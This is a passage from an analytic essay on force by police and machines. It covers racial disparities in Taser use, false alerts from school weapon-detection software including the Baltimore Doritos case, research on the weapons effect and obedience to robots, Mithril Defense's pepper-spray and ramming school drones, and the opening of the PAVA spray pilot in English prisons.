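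Population rates are also unreliable where a group has few residents. Cumbria, a rural county in northern England, has the highest recorded rate of force against Black people, at 196 reports per 1,000 Black residents. That rate is based on 234 reports and a Black population of 1,194. A few people with several reports each, or visitors whom the census counted elsewhere, could account for much of it.

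The rates measure how much force police use against each community, which matters to a city council whatever the cause. They can't show whether an officer would have treated a white person differently in the same situation.

How often officers fire a Taser once they have drawn it doesn't show whether they are biased. Officers discharged it in 8% of Taser reports involving white people, 7% of those involving Black people and 5% of those involving Asian people. The lower rate for Black people is compatible with bias against them. Suppose officers draw a Taser on 100 dangerous people of each race and fire at 8, and also draw it on 20 Black people who pose little threat and never need to fire. The discharge rate is then 8% for white people and 6.7% for Black people, close to the real figures. Without any bias, the same gap would appear if Black suspects gave in sooner.

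### Where the disparity comes from

Keele University's *Taser and Social, Ethnic and Racial Disparities research programme* (2023) is the most ambitious attempt to explain the British figures. Researchers from four universities collected data from 15 police forces, conducted more than 150 interviews, observed Taser training and patrols, and watched a small sample of body-camera footage. They asked whether the disparity came from where police work and whom they meet there, or from what happens during incidents. The National Police Chiefs' Council and the London mayor's policing office paid for it.

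Keele University's *Research methods and findings* reports that in some areas ethnicity was associated with Taser use, even relative to other kinds of force. It adds that part of this link runs through other factors, such as mental ill health, and attributes the overall disparity to interactions between many factors inside and outside policing.

The universities described this conclusion differently in public. Keele University wrote of a "complex interplay of factors", while the University of Exeter announced that structural and institutional racism primarily drove the disparity. The Justice Gap's *Structural racism behind disproportionate Taser use* explains the disparity in more detail: police send officers more often to poor, high-crime areas with larger ethnic minority populations, and individual officers' decisions are not the leading cause.

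That account is plausible, and it fits the official figures, in which most of the disparity arises before an officer chooses a Taser. But the available data give only limited support for the word "primarily". The researchers could test the geographical explanation statistically in only one police force. Police databases did not record officers' ethnicity or complaints about force, and they often lacked geographical information. Police forces also differed in how fully they recorded minor uses of force. Keele University concludes in a statistical appendix that uneven reporting probably explains some of the differences between police forces, since one that records every handcuffing will seem to use Tasers in a smaller share of incidents.

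American evidence is worse in one respect, because the United States has no equivalent national count of Taser uses. The Hill's *More black people than white die in police encounters involving tasers* summarizes a Reuters analysis of 1,081 deaths through 2018 that followed police stun-gun shocks. At least 32% of the dead were Black and at least 29% were white, in a country that is about 14% Black and 60% non-Hispanic white. On these figures, such deaths were 4.7 times as common per resident among Black people as among white people. Reuters had neither race nor ethnicity for another 26% of the dead, but if all of them were white, the ratio would still be about 2.5.

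This disparity is still in deaths rather than uses. Police could be using Tasers on Black people more often, giving them longer shocks or using them on people in poorer health. Some British evidence suggests longer shocks. Keele University cites a newspaper's account of cases that the police watchdog reviewed between 2015 and 2020, in which 60% of Black people and 29% of white people received longer shocks. But the watchdog reviews the most serious and disputed cases, so these figures don't represent Taser use in general. Chicago's records cover uses, and the racial shares there stayed about the same after patrol officers got Tasers.

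### What predicts Taser use

*Police Use of TASER*, a systematic review from Royal Holloway, University of London, looked for factors that make an officer more or less likely to use the weapon. The reviewers screened more than 13,000 records and kept 20 studies, including 15 from the United States and three from England and Wales. They sorted 30 possible factors by whether several studies had found an association with TASER use.

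| Factor | Studies that adjusted for other factors |
| --- | --- |
| Officer perceives a mental health problem | All five found more Taser use |
| Person's sex | Six of seven found an association, generally with more use on men |
| Person's ethnicity | Four of eight found an association |
| Person has a weapon | Three of four found an association, but two used the same data |
| Person's age | Three of four found no association |

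Local policy also mattered in all but one of the studies that tested it statistically, and officers generally changed how they used Tasers when the rules changed. The person's resistance nearly always mattered too, but some studies linked Tasers to more resistance and others to less, perhaps because each measured resistance differently.

The even split on ethnicity doesn't show how often race matters, because a small study can miss a real disparity and the review counts studies without estimating the size of an effect. Most of the studies also compared Tasers with other force, so they included only people on whom officers had already used force. If officers are too quick to use every kind of force on one group, that comparison will make their Taser use look fair. Measured this way, the British disparity outside London would shrink from 4.1 to 1.2.

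Only one of the 20 studies checked whether the officer had a Taser available, which is a serious gap. In England and Wales, 46% of officers who reported using force had one within reach, counting only the reports that included this information. If police send officers with Tasers to particular neighborhoods, officers will use Tasers more often on the people who live there, even if every officer makes identical decisions.

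### People in distress, and children

The Home Office figures match the review's finding on mental health. People with a mental health condition appear in 22% of force reports, 24% of Taser reports and 35% of Taser discharges. These percentages imply that officers who have a Taser out discharge it about 11% of the time when the person has such a condition and about 7% of the time otherwise. Officers record their own impression when the person hasn't told them about a condition, so some of these people may have been drunk or frightened instead.

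Fear may explain part of the gap. The Royal Holloway review notes that over a third of the British public wrongly believes people with mental health problems are likely to be violent, and suggests that officers may believe it too. But officers listed protecting the person targeted among their reasons in 43% of Taser incidents in the year to March 2022. Some of these people were presumably holding a blade to themselves. A warning dot on the chest may also work poorly on someone who is hallucinating or wants to die, so officers would fire more often even if they were no more willing to.

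Many of the community members whom the Keele researchers interviewed believed that the effects of race and mental illness combine, and that young Black men in crisis fare worst. Several were relatives or close associates of people who had died after police used a Taser, so the interviewees aren't a representative sample. But the official figures give their view some support. When police used force on someone with a mental health condition, they used a Taser in 6% of cases if the person was Black and 4% if the person was white. Because these figures are rounded, the true rate for Black people could be anywhere from about 20% to 85% higher than the rate for white people.

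Children aged 11 to 17 were the subject of 87,675 force reports, or 11% of the total, and of roughly 3,000 uses of less-lethal weapons, almost all of them Tasers. Another 995 reports involved children under 11, and in nine of these officers used a Taser without discharging it. Discharges at older children are also uncommon. Two years earlier, police used Tasers on 11-to-17-year-olds more than 3,000 times and fired in 88 cases, under 3%. Irritant spray can also be used on children in custody. The Howard League's *PAVA spray is used disproportionately against Black boys in prison* reports that PAVA had been used on 33 children and young people in England by March 2026.

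The low discharge rate suggests that officers hold back when they can see that the person is a child, or that children give in quickly. A machine would show the same restraint as the officers only if its designers gave it a reliable way to judge age, which is difficult even for an officer standing next to a tall 13-year-old in a hooded coat.

### How software raises a weapon alert

Some machines choose, or at least suggest, whom to use force against. The closest example in wide use is software that many American schools have bought to search security-camera footage for guns. It doesn't apply force, but its alerts can bring armed police to a particular person, and a drone built to confront a school attacker could launch on the same alert.

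Typically, a neural network trained on pictures of guns examines the video frame by frame and scores any region that resembles a gun. If the score passes a set threshold, often in several consecutive frames, the system sends an image or a short clip to a human reviewer, who dismisses the alert or passes it to the school or the police.

Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also flags more phones, umbrellas and drill handles. The network learned from a collection full of guns but operates in hallways that contain almost none, so its score is not the probability that the object is a gun.

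### Baltimore County, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old boy was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school's detection software, made by Omnilert, flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. Police arrived with guns drawn, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, and the object in the image turned out to be the Doritos bag.

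According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security department reviewed the alert and canceled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal didn't realize it had been canceled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software had sent its alert to people to verify.

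That defense is right about the software, but it is unpersuasive about the system as a whole. In Baltimore County, an alert reached several people at once, and the response went ahead even though someone had cancelled the alert. A machine that is meant to wait for human approval has to do nothing until someone approves.

The case also complicates the argument for replacing guns with less-lethal weapons. The officers did not fire, and they had strong reason not to, since they might have killed the boy. An operator with a Taser on a drone could have thought a shock was the cautious choice. That would have lowered the risk of killing the boy by mistake, but perhaps made it more likely that he would be mistakenly hurt.

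The same company's software has also missed a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot a classmate dead and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's system, which raised no alert because the gun was not visible enough to the cameras.

### How reliable is machine vision?

General AI models have become very good at recognizing what is in a picture, but a high score on single pictures overstates how dependable they are over many. A model that identifies 97% of pictures correctly has only about an 86% chance of getting five in a row right, if its mistakes are unrelated.

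General tests of image recognition also don't measure how well a system detects weapons. A gun detector is usually a specialized network that looks for a few kinds of object in grainy video, and it could do better or worse than a general model. The gap between performance on one try and over many tries is still a useful warning, because a detector checks video of the same doorway thousands of times a day and could make a mistake each time.

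A buyer needs two numbers from its own site: how many false alerts each camera produces per day, and what share of replica guns the software detects when testers carry them past the cameras in ordinary light and crowds. A vendor's single "accuracy" figure includes neither. Software that never raised an alert would be right about almost every frame in a school, because almost no frame contains a gun.

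### One false alert per camera every thousand days

Suppose a school has 100 cameras, and each produces only one false alert every 1,000 days. Together they produce one every ten days, or about 36 a year.

Most schools never have a gunman. If a real gun appeared on the school's cameras once in 50 years and the software detected it 90% of the time, the school would get about 3,650 false alerts and 1.8 real ones over a century. Any given alert would have about one chance in 2,000 of being real.

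The table adds a reviewer who wrongly dismisses 5% of the real guns, and it shows two levels of skill at dismissing false alerts. All these rates are invented.

| Who checks the alert | False alerts acted on per year | Chance that an alert acted on is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 36 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reviewer who dismisses 95% of false alerts | 1.8 | 1 in 108 |
| Reviewer who dismisses 99% of false alerts | 0.4 | 1 in 22 |

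An autonomous machine that sprayed irritant on every alert would spray someone by mistake every ten days. If the better reviewer checked each alert first, this would happen about once in three years, but 21 of every 22 people sprayed would still be unarmed. In a district with 100 such schools, there would be about 37 mistakes a year with the better reviewer and about 180 with the other.

Real reviewers may do worse than these figures, because they would see about 2,000 harmless alerts for each gun. After years of dismissing phones and snack bags, a reviewer may dismiss the gun as well. One who is afraid of missing a gun may approve any doubtful alert, particularly if the weapon is only a "non-lethal" one. If the reviewer sees only the cropped image that the software misclassified, their judgment isn't very independent of the software's. A live view and a few seconds of earlier video showing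 the boy eating from the bag would help more than a second person looking at the same still.

How much error is tolerable depends on what the alert sets off. Thirty-six false alerts a year may be acceptable if each takes a reviewer half a minute, but would be intolerable if each led to a shock. A school or police department therefore can't take a threshold that worked for notifying staff and use it to aim a weapon.

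### Who would bear the machine's mistakes

A good argument for letting software select targets is that it removes the individual officer's prejudice from that step. But if the British disparity comes mostly from where police go, the benefit may be modest. Suppose two schools have 1,000 students each and use the same software, which makes errors at the same rate on every camera. If one school has 100 cameras and the other has 20, the first gets about 36 false alerts a year and the second about 7. If the school with more cameras has mostly Black students, they will bear most of the mistakes even if the software is unbiased.

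The software may also make more errors on some people than others, depending on lighting, clothing and the pictures it was trained on. Testers can check this by having people with different skin tones and body sizes walk past the cameras with the same harmless objects, including crutches and other mobility aids. They should report false alerts per person who passes as well as per camera, because even a poor system will produce few false alerts in a quiet corridor.

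Behavior is harder to use as a trigger for force than the presence of an object. A machine that fires at anyone who ignores a recorded order would not allow for the deafness, illness or language barriers that Chicago's officers must consider. Officers already discharge Tasers more readily at people with mental health conditions, but some recognize the condition and slow down, whereas a machine following this rule would treat it as resistance every time.

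## Judging whether the machine will calm or worsen a confrontation

When someone ignores a machine's order, the encounter can still end without anyone getting hurt. That outcome depends largely on whether the machine makes that person, and whoever controls the machine, calmer or more aggressive. There are two opposed predictions about which effect it will have.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for restraint in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person because hesitating could get them killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the target has been identified with confidence, and if it waits too long, the army may lose only a robot. Arkin wrote about war, but the argument may suit policing even better. A man alone in a room who swings a bat at a drone threatens nobody,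 so he wouldn't count as an assailant on Chicago's scale, and the operator doesn't need to hurt him in self-defense.

The pessimistic prediction combines a claim about suspects with a claim about operators. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz argued that the sight of a weapon can make people more aggressive. Ariel also uses this weapons effect to explain the City of London results, though the trial couldn't confirm it. The claim about operators comes from people like Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) quotes his warning that when force is easy, remote and free of risk, "it's going to be overused".

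Mithril Defense, which makes drones to confront school shooters, starts from the same fact as Arkin, that a machine has no life to protect, but reaches a different conclusion. The Droning Company repeats a description of the drones as "stupidly brave" because they can confront someone who is firing. At a demonstration covered by the Dallas Observer, Texas state senator Royce West recalled that officers hesitated to enter a classroom during the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde because they were in danger too. A machine lacks that reason to hold back, just as it lacks one reason to shoot in a panic, so whether it waits or charges depends on its operator's orders.

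Police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, used a robot to handle a standoff patiently in March 2024. According to the Massachusetts State Police, they sent a robot dog named Roscoe into a house where an armed man had barricaded himself. He knocked it over and later shot it three times. An officer in Roscoe's place might have died or shot back. Instead, police put tear gas into the house and arrested him. This is only one case, and Roscoe was unarmed, so it supports sending in a robot but not arming it.

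### The weapons effect

In *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli* (1967), Berkowitz and Anthony LePage reported an experiment with 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student received one or seven mild electric shocks, supposedly as another student's rating of his work, and then rated that student's work in the same way. For some participants, guns lay on the table beside the shock key.

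Students who had received seven shocks gave back an average of 4.7 when the table was empty and about 6 when it held guns. Students who had received only one shock gave back 3.1 when the table was empty and slightly fewer when it held guns. The weapons therefore seemed to increase aggression only in people who already had a reason to be angry, and many people whom police drones confront will have such a reason.

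Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Page and Scheidt (1971), in *The Elusive Weapons Effect*, argued that participants might have guessed what the experiment was about and played along. In *Effects of Situational Aggression Cues*, Carlson, Marcus-Newhall and Miller (1990) pooled the available studies and found instead that weapons and similar cues did increase aggression. They also found that suspicious participants tended to hold back, which would hide the effect.

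The largest later review is *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals, and Aggressive Behavior* by Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman (2018), which combined 151 estimates from 78 studies with 7,668 participants. In a simple average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people and aggressive behavior, but did not significantly increase anger.

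The review then tested for publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published than others. Suppose that seeing a gun has no effect and 40 laboratories test it. About one will find a statistically significant increase by chance. If journals print that study and ignore most of the rest, the published average will show an effect that doesn't exist. Statisticians look for signs of this bias, such as a shortage of small studies with weak results, and estimate what the average would be without it. Some of the averages were not very robust to these tests, and the review concluded that published research tends to overestimate the weapons effect for some outcomes.

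Decades of positive findings support the effect, but skeptics can reply that selective publication may account for much of the evidence on behavior, which matters most here. They seem to be right that the effect is smaller than the early studies suggest. Even a smaller effect could matter, though, for a machine that confronts hundreds of angry people.

The laboratory setting also differs from a police encounter. In Berkowitz and LePage's experiment, students could punish someone while guns lay unused on a table. A person facing an armed drone may get hurt, and so has a strong reason to give in. Officers in England and Wales discharge a Taser in only about one use in thirteen, so most people apparently stop resisting before officers fire, or were not resisting much to begin with.

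On this evidence, the weapons effect alone is too uncertain to justify banning armed machines, but it is a reason not to display a weapon until a warning is needed. A drone that keeps its weapon out of sight while it films and speaks to an angry person can still show it later, whereas the person can't forget a weapon they have already seen.

### Obeying robots and attacking them

A warning prevents force only if the person heeds it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews experiments on whether people obey robots, which have had mixed results. In one, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they saw it as more humanlike, but several others found that a humanlike appearance made no significant difference. One study found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the human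 experimenter, while another found that they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

In Cormier and colleagues' *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), participants did a tedious computer task while either a person or a small robot urged them to continue. They protested more to the robot, but just under half still worked for it until the end, compared with most of those supervised by the person. Jois and Wagner tested punishment in *What Happens When Robots Punish?* (2021). According to McClurg's summary, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and may not accept a robot's authority to punish them.

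Emergencies may make people more obedient. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a hallway with smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although many had just watched it navigate badly. But the robot was offering them a way out, and people fleeing a fire have a very different motive from people fleeing arrest.

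None of these experiments used a weapon, and most of the tasks were trivial. The experiments also apply better to an autonomous machine than to a remotely operated one, because a suspect who hears an officer through a drone's loudspeaker is deciding whether to obey a person. If people do reject punishment by robots, fewer would obey a warning from an autonomous machine than the same warning from a person. The machine would then move to the next level of force more often, even under identical rules. A department could reduce this problem by having a human speak, identify themselves and answer questions.

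People also attack robots that pose no threat. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping mall who blocked, kicked and hit a robot. The researchers programmed it to predict where trouble was likely and move toward adults, which reduced the abuse. As Arkin argues machines can, the robot retreated without losing face. But the children's behavior shows that attacking a machine isn't good evidence of an intention to attack people.

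### Defending yourself against a machine

A person who hits a robot may sometimes be acting in lawful self-defense. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that US law generally requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent and a proportional response. The belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. In the paper's example, a delivery robot quietly follows someone home at night and then speeds up to pass. The person could reasonably believe that an attack was imminent and hit the robot, even though it was not going to attack.

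Force against a robot is easier to justify as proportionate than force against a person. A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so someone may be justified in destroying it even when the threat is minor. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that courts should demand less of someone facing a robot than of someone facing a person, because people have no settled understanding of what a robot's movements mean. A person who steps back after a fight shows that they are withdrawing, but a robot that reverses could be leaving or preparing to charge forward.

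This analysis concerns ground robots with ordinary jobs, such as deliveries. Zhu and colleagues think the argument is weaker for drones because they usually stay farther away. That reason doesn't apply when a drone flies at someone's face. The argument is also harder to apply to police machines, because US states commonly forbid people to resist a lawful arrest by force, though many allow some defense against excessive force. The defense looks strongest for an innocent student who knocks down a private company's drone after a false alarm.

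The operator may see only a raised arm and take it for resistance. A sensible rule would forbid using more force in response to damage or attempted damage to the machine unless the person also threatens someone. Otherwise a lawful act of self-defense could lead to a worse injury, and the department would lose the main benefit of sending an expendable machine.

### Distance and the operator

The classic evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give increasingly strong shocks to another man, who was actually an actor receiving none. When the actor was in another room, 65% of participants went to the highest level. That share fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

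These figures fit Stanley's fear, but sound alone made very little difference. When participants could hear the victim's protests through the wall, about 63% still gave the strongest shock. A microphone on a drone may therefore restore less restraint than its designers hope. When participants chose the level themselves, nearly all kept the shocks mild, so the experiments don't show that distant people want to hurt anyone. Distance weakened their resistance to someone else's instructions, so it may matter most when a commander or software is prompting the operator to act.

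Distance from the person giving orders, by contrast, reduced obedience. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the highest level. This suggests that, as a precaution in remote operations, the operator's supervisor should have no way to press for more force over the operator's objections. It also suggests that a suspect may find an order from a loudspeaker easier to ignore than one from an officer in the doorway.

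*Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (Rutchick et al., 2017) tested remote technology more directly. Students operated a machine that appeared to kill ladybugs but harmed none. Those who operated it remotely tried to kill more than those who were near it. Killing ladybugs is very different from killing people, but the experiment at least isolates the effect of distance.

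Evidence from military drone crews suggests that operators don't treat violence through a screen as a game. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Many crews watch their targets for hours and then see the results of a strike. Some are clearly affected by what they have done, although that doesn't mean they were more restrained beforehand. A school drone pilot gets much less of this exposure and may see a face for ten seconds.

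### A school shooting in virtual reality

McClurg and Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University tested whether an autonomous robot could interfere with an attacker. They had 150 male participants, mostly in their twenties, play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, where two students killed 13 people in 1999. After training and a tour of the school, participants had five minutes from their first shot to shoot as many computer-controlled students and teachers as they could.

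In most versions, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the shooter's way. The "aggressive" robots predicted where the shooter would be in five seconds and raced there, while the "passive" ones followed five meters behind. Some robots only moved, some also had strobe lights and a siren, and some added puffs of smoke. Each of the five groups had 30 participants. McClurg dropped two other planned versions because people in early tests rarely noticed a passive robot without smoke.

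| Robots in the school | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive, no added distraction | 32.1 | 9% fewer |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 | 17% fewer |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | 30% fewer |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | 46.6% fewer |

The last result is the strongest and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 24 fewer victims. Among the aggressive robots, smoke also led to significantly fewer victims than lights and siren alone, a 36% reduction (p = 0.021). These p-values are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, which makes a chance result less likely to count as significant.

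Other comparisons were weaker. Together, the robot groups had 25.5% fewer victims than the group without robots, but this result narrowly lost significance after the correction (p = 0.057). Adding lights and a siren to an aggressive robot had no significant effect. When both robots had smoke, charging the shooter instead of following also had no significant effect, although participants looked at the aggressive robot about 10% of the time and at the passive one only 3.5%. McClurg's averages also imply that the aggressive robot with lights and siren but no smoke wasn't clearly better than no robot, since chance would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time.

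The headline figure of 46.6% may also come from comparing groups in two different studies. According to the paper's description of its setup, the group without robots came from an earlier study, although a table caption includes it in this one. If the group was separate, participants weren't randomly assigned between it and the others, so differences in recruitment or training could explain some of the gap. The smoke result doesn't have this problem, because it compares groups within the new experiment. It is the most trustworthy finding, and it suggests that blocking a shooter's view matters more than confronting him.

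McClurg argues that the role-play was realistic enough to be useful. Earlier work found that participants resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims, and most said they took the task seriously. But participants were told to shoot as many people as possible, so they had no reason to surrender, panic, take a hostage or kill themselves, and they had no fear of pain. The experiment therefore measured how much a robot interfered with someone determined to continue, and can't show whether it would provoke or calm a real person.

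The simulated robots also worked perfectly, always had the shooter's location and never chased the wrong person. The smoke didn't choke anyone or hide the exits, and McClurg lists slower evacuation as something to study next. The results are a reason to study smoke, but they aren't evidence that pepper spray or ramming would work, because the robots carried no irritant and hit nobody.

### Mithril's drones in Florida, Georgia and Colorado

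Mithril Defense, based in Austin, Texas, sells its school drones under the name Campus Guardian Angel. Justin Marston, its chief executive, got the idea from the small drones that Ukrainian and Russian forces use against each other. The drones wait in boxes in school hallways. When a teacher raises the alarm through an app or a panic button, pilots in Austin take control and fly them toward the attacker. A camera with weapon-detection software can also trigger a response, according to DroneXL, but the drones are still remotely operated.

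*Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025) reports that the state committed $557,000 to a pilot program in Broward, Leon and Volusia counties. Deltona High School in Volusia, with about 1,700 students, was the first to install the system. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school planned to have 39 drones. In August 2026, WTXL reported that workers were finishing the installations in all three counties. The state has approved another $564,000 for the current school year.

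Georgia set aside $550,000 for five high schools, which DroneXL (2026) lists as Coffee County, Forsyth Central, Gainesville, River Ridge and Statesboro. In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a new charter school, is paying for its own system.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Mithril charges about 50 cents per square foot a year, which it says is roughly $8 per child per month, or $96 a year. The Washington Times (2025) quotes an education finance professor who estimated about $20 per student per year and called it a bargain compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. The $96 estimate fits Florida's budget better. If the three schools split the first grant equally, Deltona's share would be about $109 per student, though some of that may pay for equipment that lasts several years.

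No school had used the drones against a real shooter when The Philadelphia Inquirer described the program in July 2026, in *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. The press coverage through October mentions no such use either. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described reaching an attacker within 15 seconds as the company's aim.

### From the alarm to the impact

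Marston told Prieur that the drones escalate in steps. They start with a siren and an order to drop the gun, lie down and surrender. If the person doesn't comply, the pilot covers them in pepper spray. If they still don't stop, the pilot rams them at 50 or 60 miles per hour. The Washington Times reported an extra step with flash-bang grenades before ramming, but the 2026 reports generally leave it out.

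| Step | What should happen | How it could go too far or skip ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | A teacher reports a shooter | A mistaken report launches the drones just as a true one does |
| Check | Staff in Austin ask school or local police to confirm the threat | The drones may arrive before any officer can look |
| Siren and order | The person drops the gun and lies down | The person may not hear or understand, or may be an unarmed student with nothing to drop |
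| Pepper spray | The person can't see to shoot and gives up | Coughing, stumbling or covering the face may look like refusal |
| Ramming | The drone knocks the attacker down | The person may surrender too late for the pilot to turn away |
| Handover | Pilots hold back while police make the arrest | Another drone may keep attacking, or officers may arrive ready to shoot |

The check is weaker than it first appears. Khristof Oborski, the company's tactical operations director, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that his team relies heavily on police to verify a threat and also listens to the caller. The team treats a "frantic and screaming" caller as a strong sign that the alarm is real. But a teacher who has mistaken a toy for a gun may be just as frantic, and one hiding from a real shooter may whisper. If the alarm comes from a camera, there may be no caller. Weapon-detection software put a Florida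 school into lockdown over a clarinet, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025).

An officer can rarely cross a large school in 15 seconds, so the pilot's view through the drone's camera will often be the last check before the drone uses force. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might target a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter. The second mistake is plausible because the officer and the shooter would both be moving through the halls with a gun. Michael Dorn, another consultant, told Blad that several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate the attacker before the attacker moves.

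It is also unclear whether pilots must follow the sequence. The Colorado Sun describes them deciding second by second whether to use lights, alarms, pepper gel or ramming, which suggests they can choose in any order. The Washington Times says that only a sworn school district officer may authorize force. DroneXL, reporting a *Wall Street Journal* story from April 2026, says that pilots reserve the right to act independently but defer to police in most cases. The policy may have changed between the two reports. If an officer must authorize force, a slow reply could delay the drones until they can no longer help. A pilot who may act independently can go straight to ramming.

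A pilot would be right to skip steps if they can see someone shooting children. Marston wants to reach an attacker in 15 seconds and incapacitate them within about a minute, and people could die during a series of warnings. But pilots who train for that case might act just as quickly against a boy holding a dark object. The company could let pilots skip the order only when they see someone firing or about to fire, and require them to give everyone else time to respond.

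Pepper spray would make it harder for the attacker to comply. Marston says it will make it very hard for them to see anything, and a blinded person can't see where the drone is or whether police have arrived. They may keep hold of a gun because their whole body has tensed. The pilot then has to decide whether they are refusing to comply, probably while watching through a camera, with gel in the air and students running past. DroneXL reports that the drones launch in waves of three, so three pilots may interpret the same movements differently. One could be telling the person to lie still while another starts to ram them.

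A pilot who commits to ramming someone has little chance to stop. At 60 miles per hour, a drone travels about 27 meters in a second. If the video delay and the pilot's reaction together take half a second, the drone covers more than 13 meters before it begins to turn. Someone who drops a gun when the drone is closer than that will probably still be hit.

The impact could also be severe. The drone reportedly weighs between 2.5 and 6 pounds. At 60 miles per hour, it would carry about 400 to 980 joules of energy, or three to eight times that of a 90-mile-per-hour baseball. Breaking the plastic would absorb some of the energy, but DroneXL and The Droning Company both describe metal tips that can shatter windows, and those could badly injure an eye. Marston compared the blow to one from a baseball bat. He told The Colorado Sun, "You probably don't die," though news reports usually call the drone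 nonlethal. Under Chicago's rule on baton blows to the head, aiming the drone at someone's head would arguably be deadly force too.

A failed connection could leave the sequence unfinished at any point. Marston told Prieur that pilots fly the drones over "a secure channel on the internet", but Community Impact (2026) reports that he said the company uses a network separate from both the internet and the school's Wi-Fi. Yona writes in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* that the drones do use the school's Wi-Fi to reach its cameras. A school needs to know which account is true, and what a drone does if it loses the link at full speed. The drone should brake and land, even though that would also help a real attacker who jammed the signal.

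The drones may also change how police behave. Bill King, Mithril's co-founder, told People Newspapers (2026) that the aim is to "soften up the target" so that officers don't hesitate when they arrive. This is appealing after Uvalde, where officers waited to confront the gunman. But if the alarm was false, hesitation may save the life of a student whom officers find blinded, bleeding and perhaps still moving.

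Pilots may also face confrontations other than mass shootings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Marston said that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife. This happens much more often than a mass shooting, and a frightened teenager with a knife may put it down if everyone backs away and talks. The machine's ability to wait would be most valuable here, but Mithril has built its pilots' training and targets around speed. Rick Goodrich, the security chief of the Boerne school district in Texas, described a more cautious use to DroneLife (2025). In his district's training up to then, the drones had only sent officers live images and reports.

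Florida plans to count violent incidents at its pilot schools, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer, but it will probably learn very little about stopping shooters. Blad cites 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by late May 2026. At that rate, with about 100,000 public schools nationwide, nine average schools would have one such shooting roughly every 330 years. High schools face a higher risk, but even at several times that rate, most pilot programs would have no attack to study. The state is much more likely to see false alarms, accidental launches and students with knives, so it will learn from those events whether pilots can wait.

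## Assessing use in prisons and police cells

Prisoners can't run from a weapon. The only witnesses may be officers and other prisoners, and the prison keeps the video and writes the report. Staff also give prisoners orders all day, about when to eat, wash and go back to their cells. Each refusal is a chance to use a weapon, so officers who were given spray for self-defense can gradually come to use it to enforce the daily routine.

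Confinement also strengthens the case for weapons, because the victim of a group attack can't leave either, and officers may need several minutes to gather enough colleagues to step in. But prison staff can often close a door and wait, an option police on a street rarely have. The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from the use of PAVA spray in England and Wales.

### The PAVA pilot

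For years, only a national team of specialist officers could use PAVA spray in prisons, and only with a senior commander's approval. The prison service then gave it to ordinary officers at four men's prisons (Hull, Preston, Risley and Wealstun) for about six months ending in mid-2018. It paired each prison with a similar one that had no PAVA. In December 2018 the Prison Reform Trust, a charity that opposed giving the spray to all officers, reprinted the official evaluation alongside its own critique.

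Officers received half a day's training. They could use PAVA only against a threat of serious harm, when they had no other reasonable option, and never in a planned operation. The evaluators interviewed 125 prisoners and 123 staff across the eight prisons, and examined all 50 incidents in which an officer drew the spray.

| What was happening | Drawn only | Sprayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence between prisoners | 4 | 10 |
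| Assault on staff | 5 | 13 |
| Refusing an order, with aggression or threats | 2 | 5 |
| Refusing an order, with no threat | 5 | 3 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

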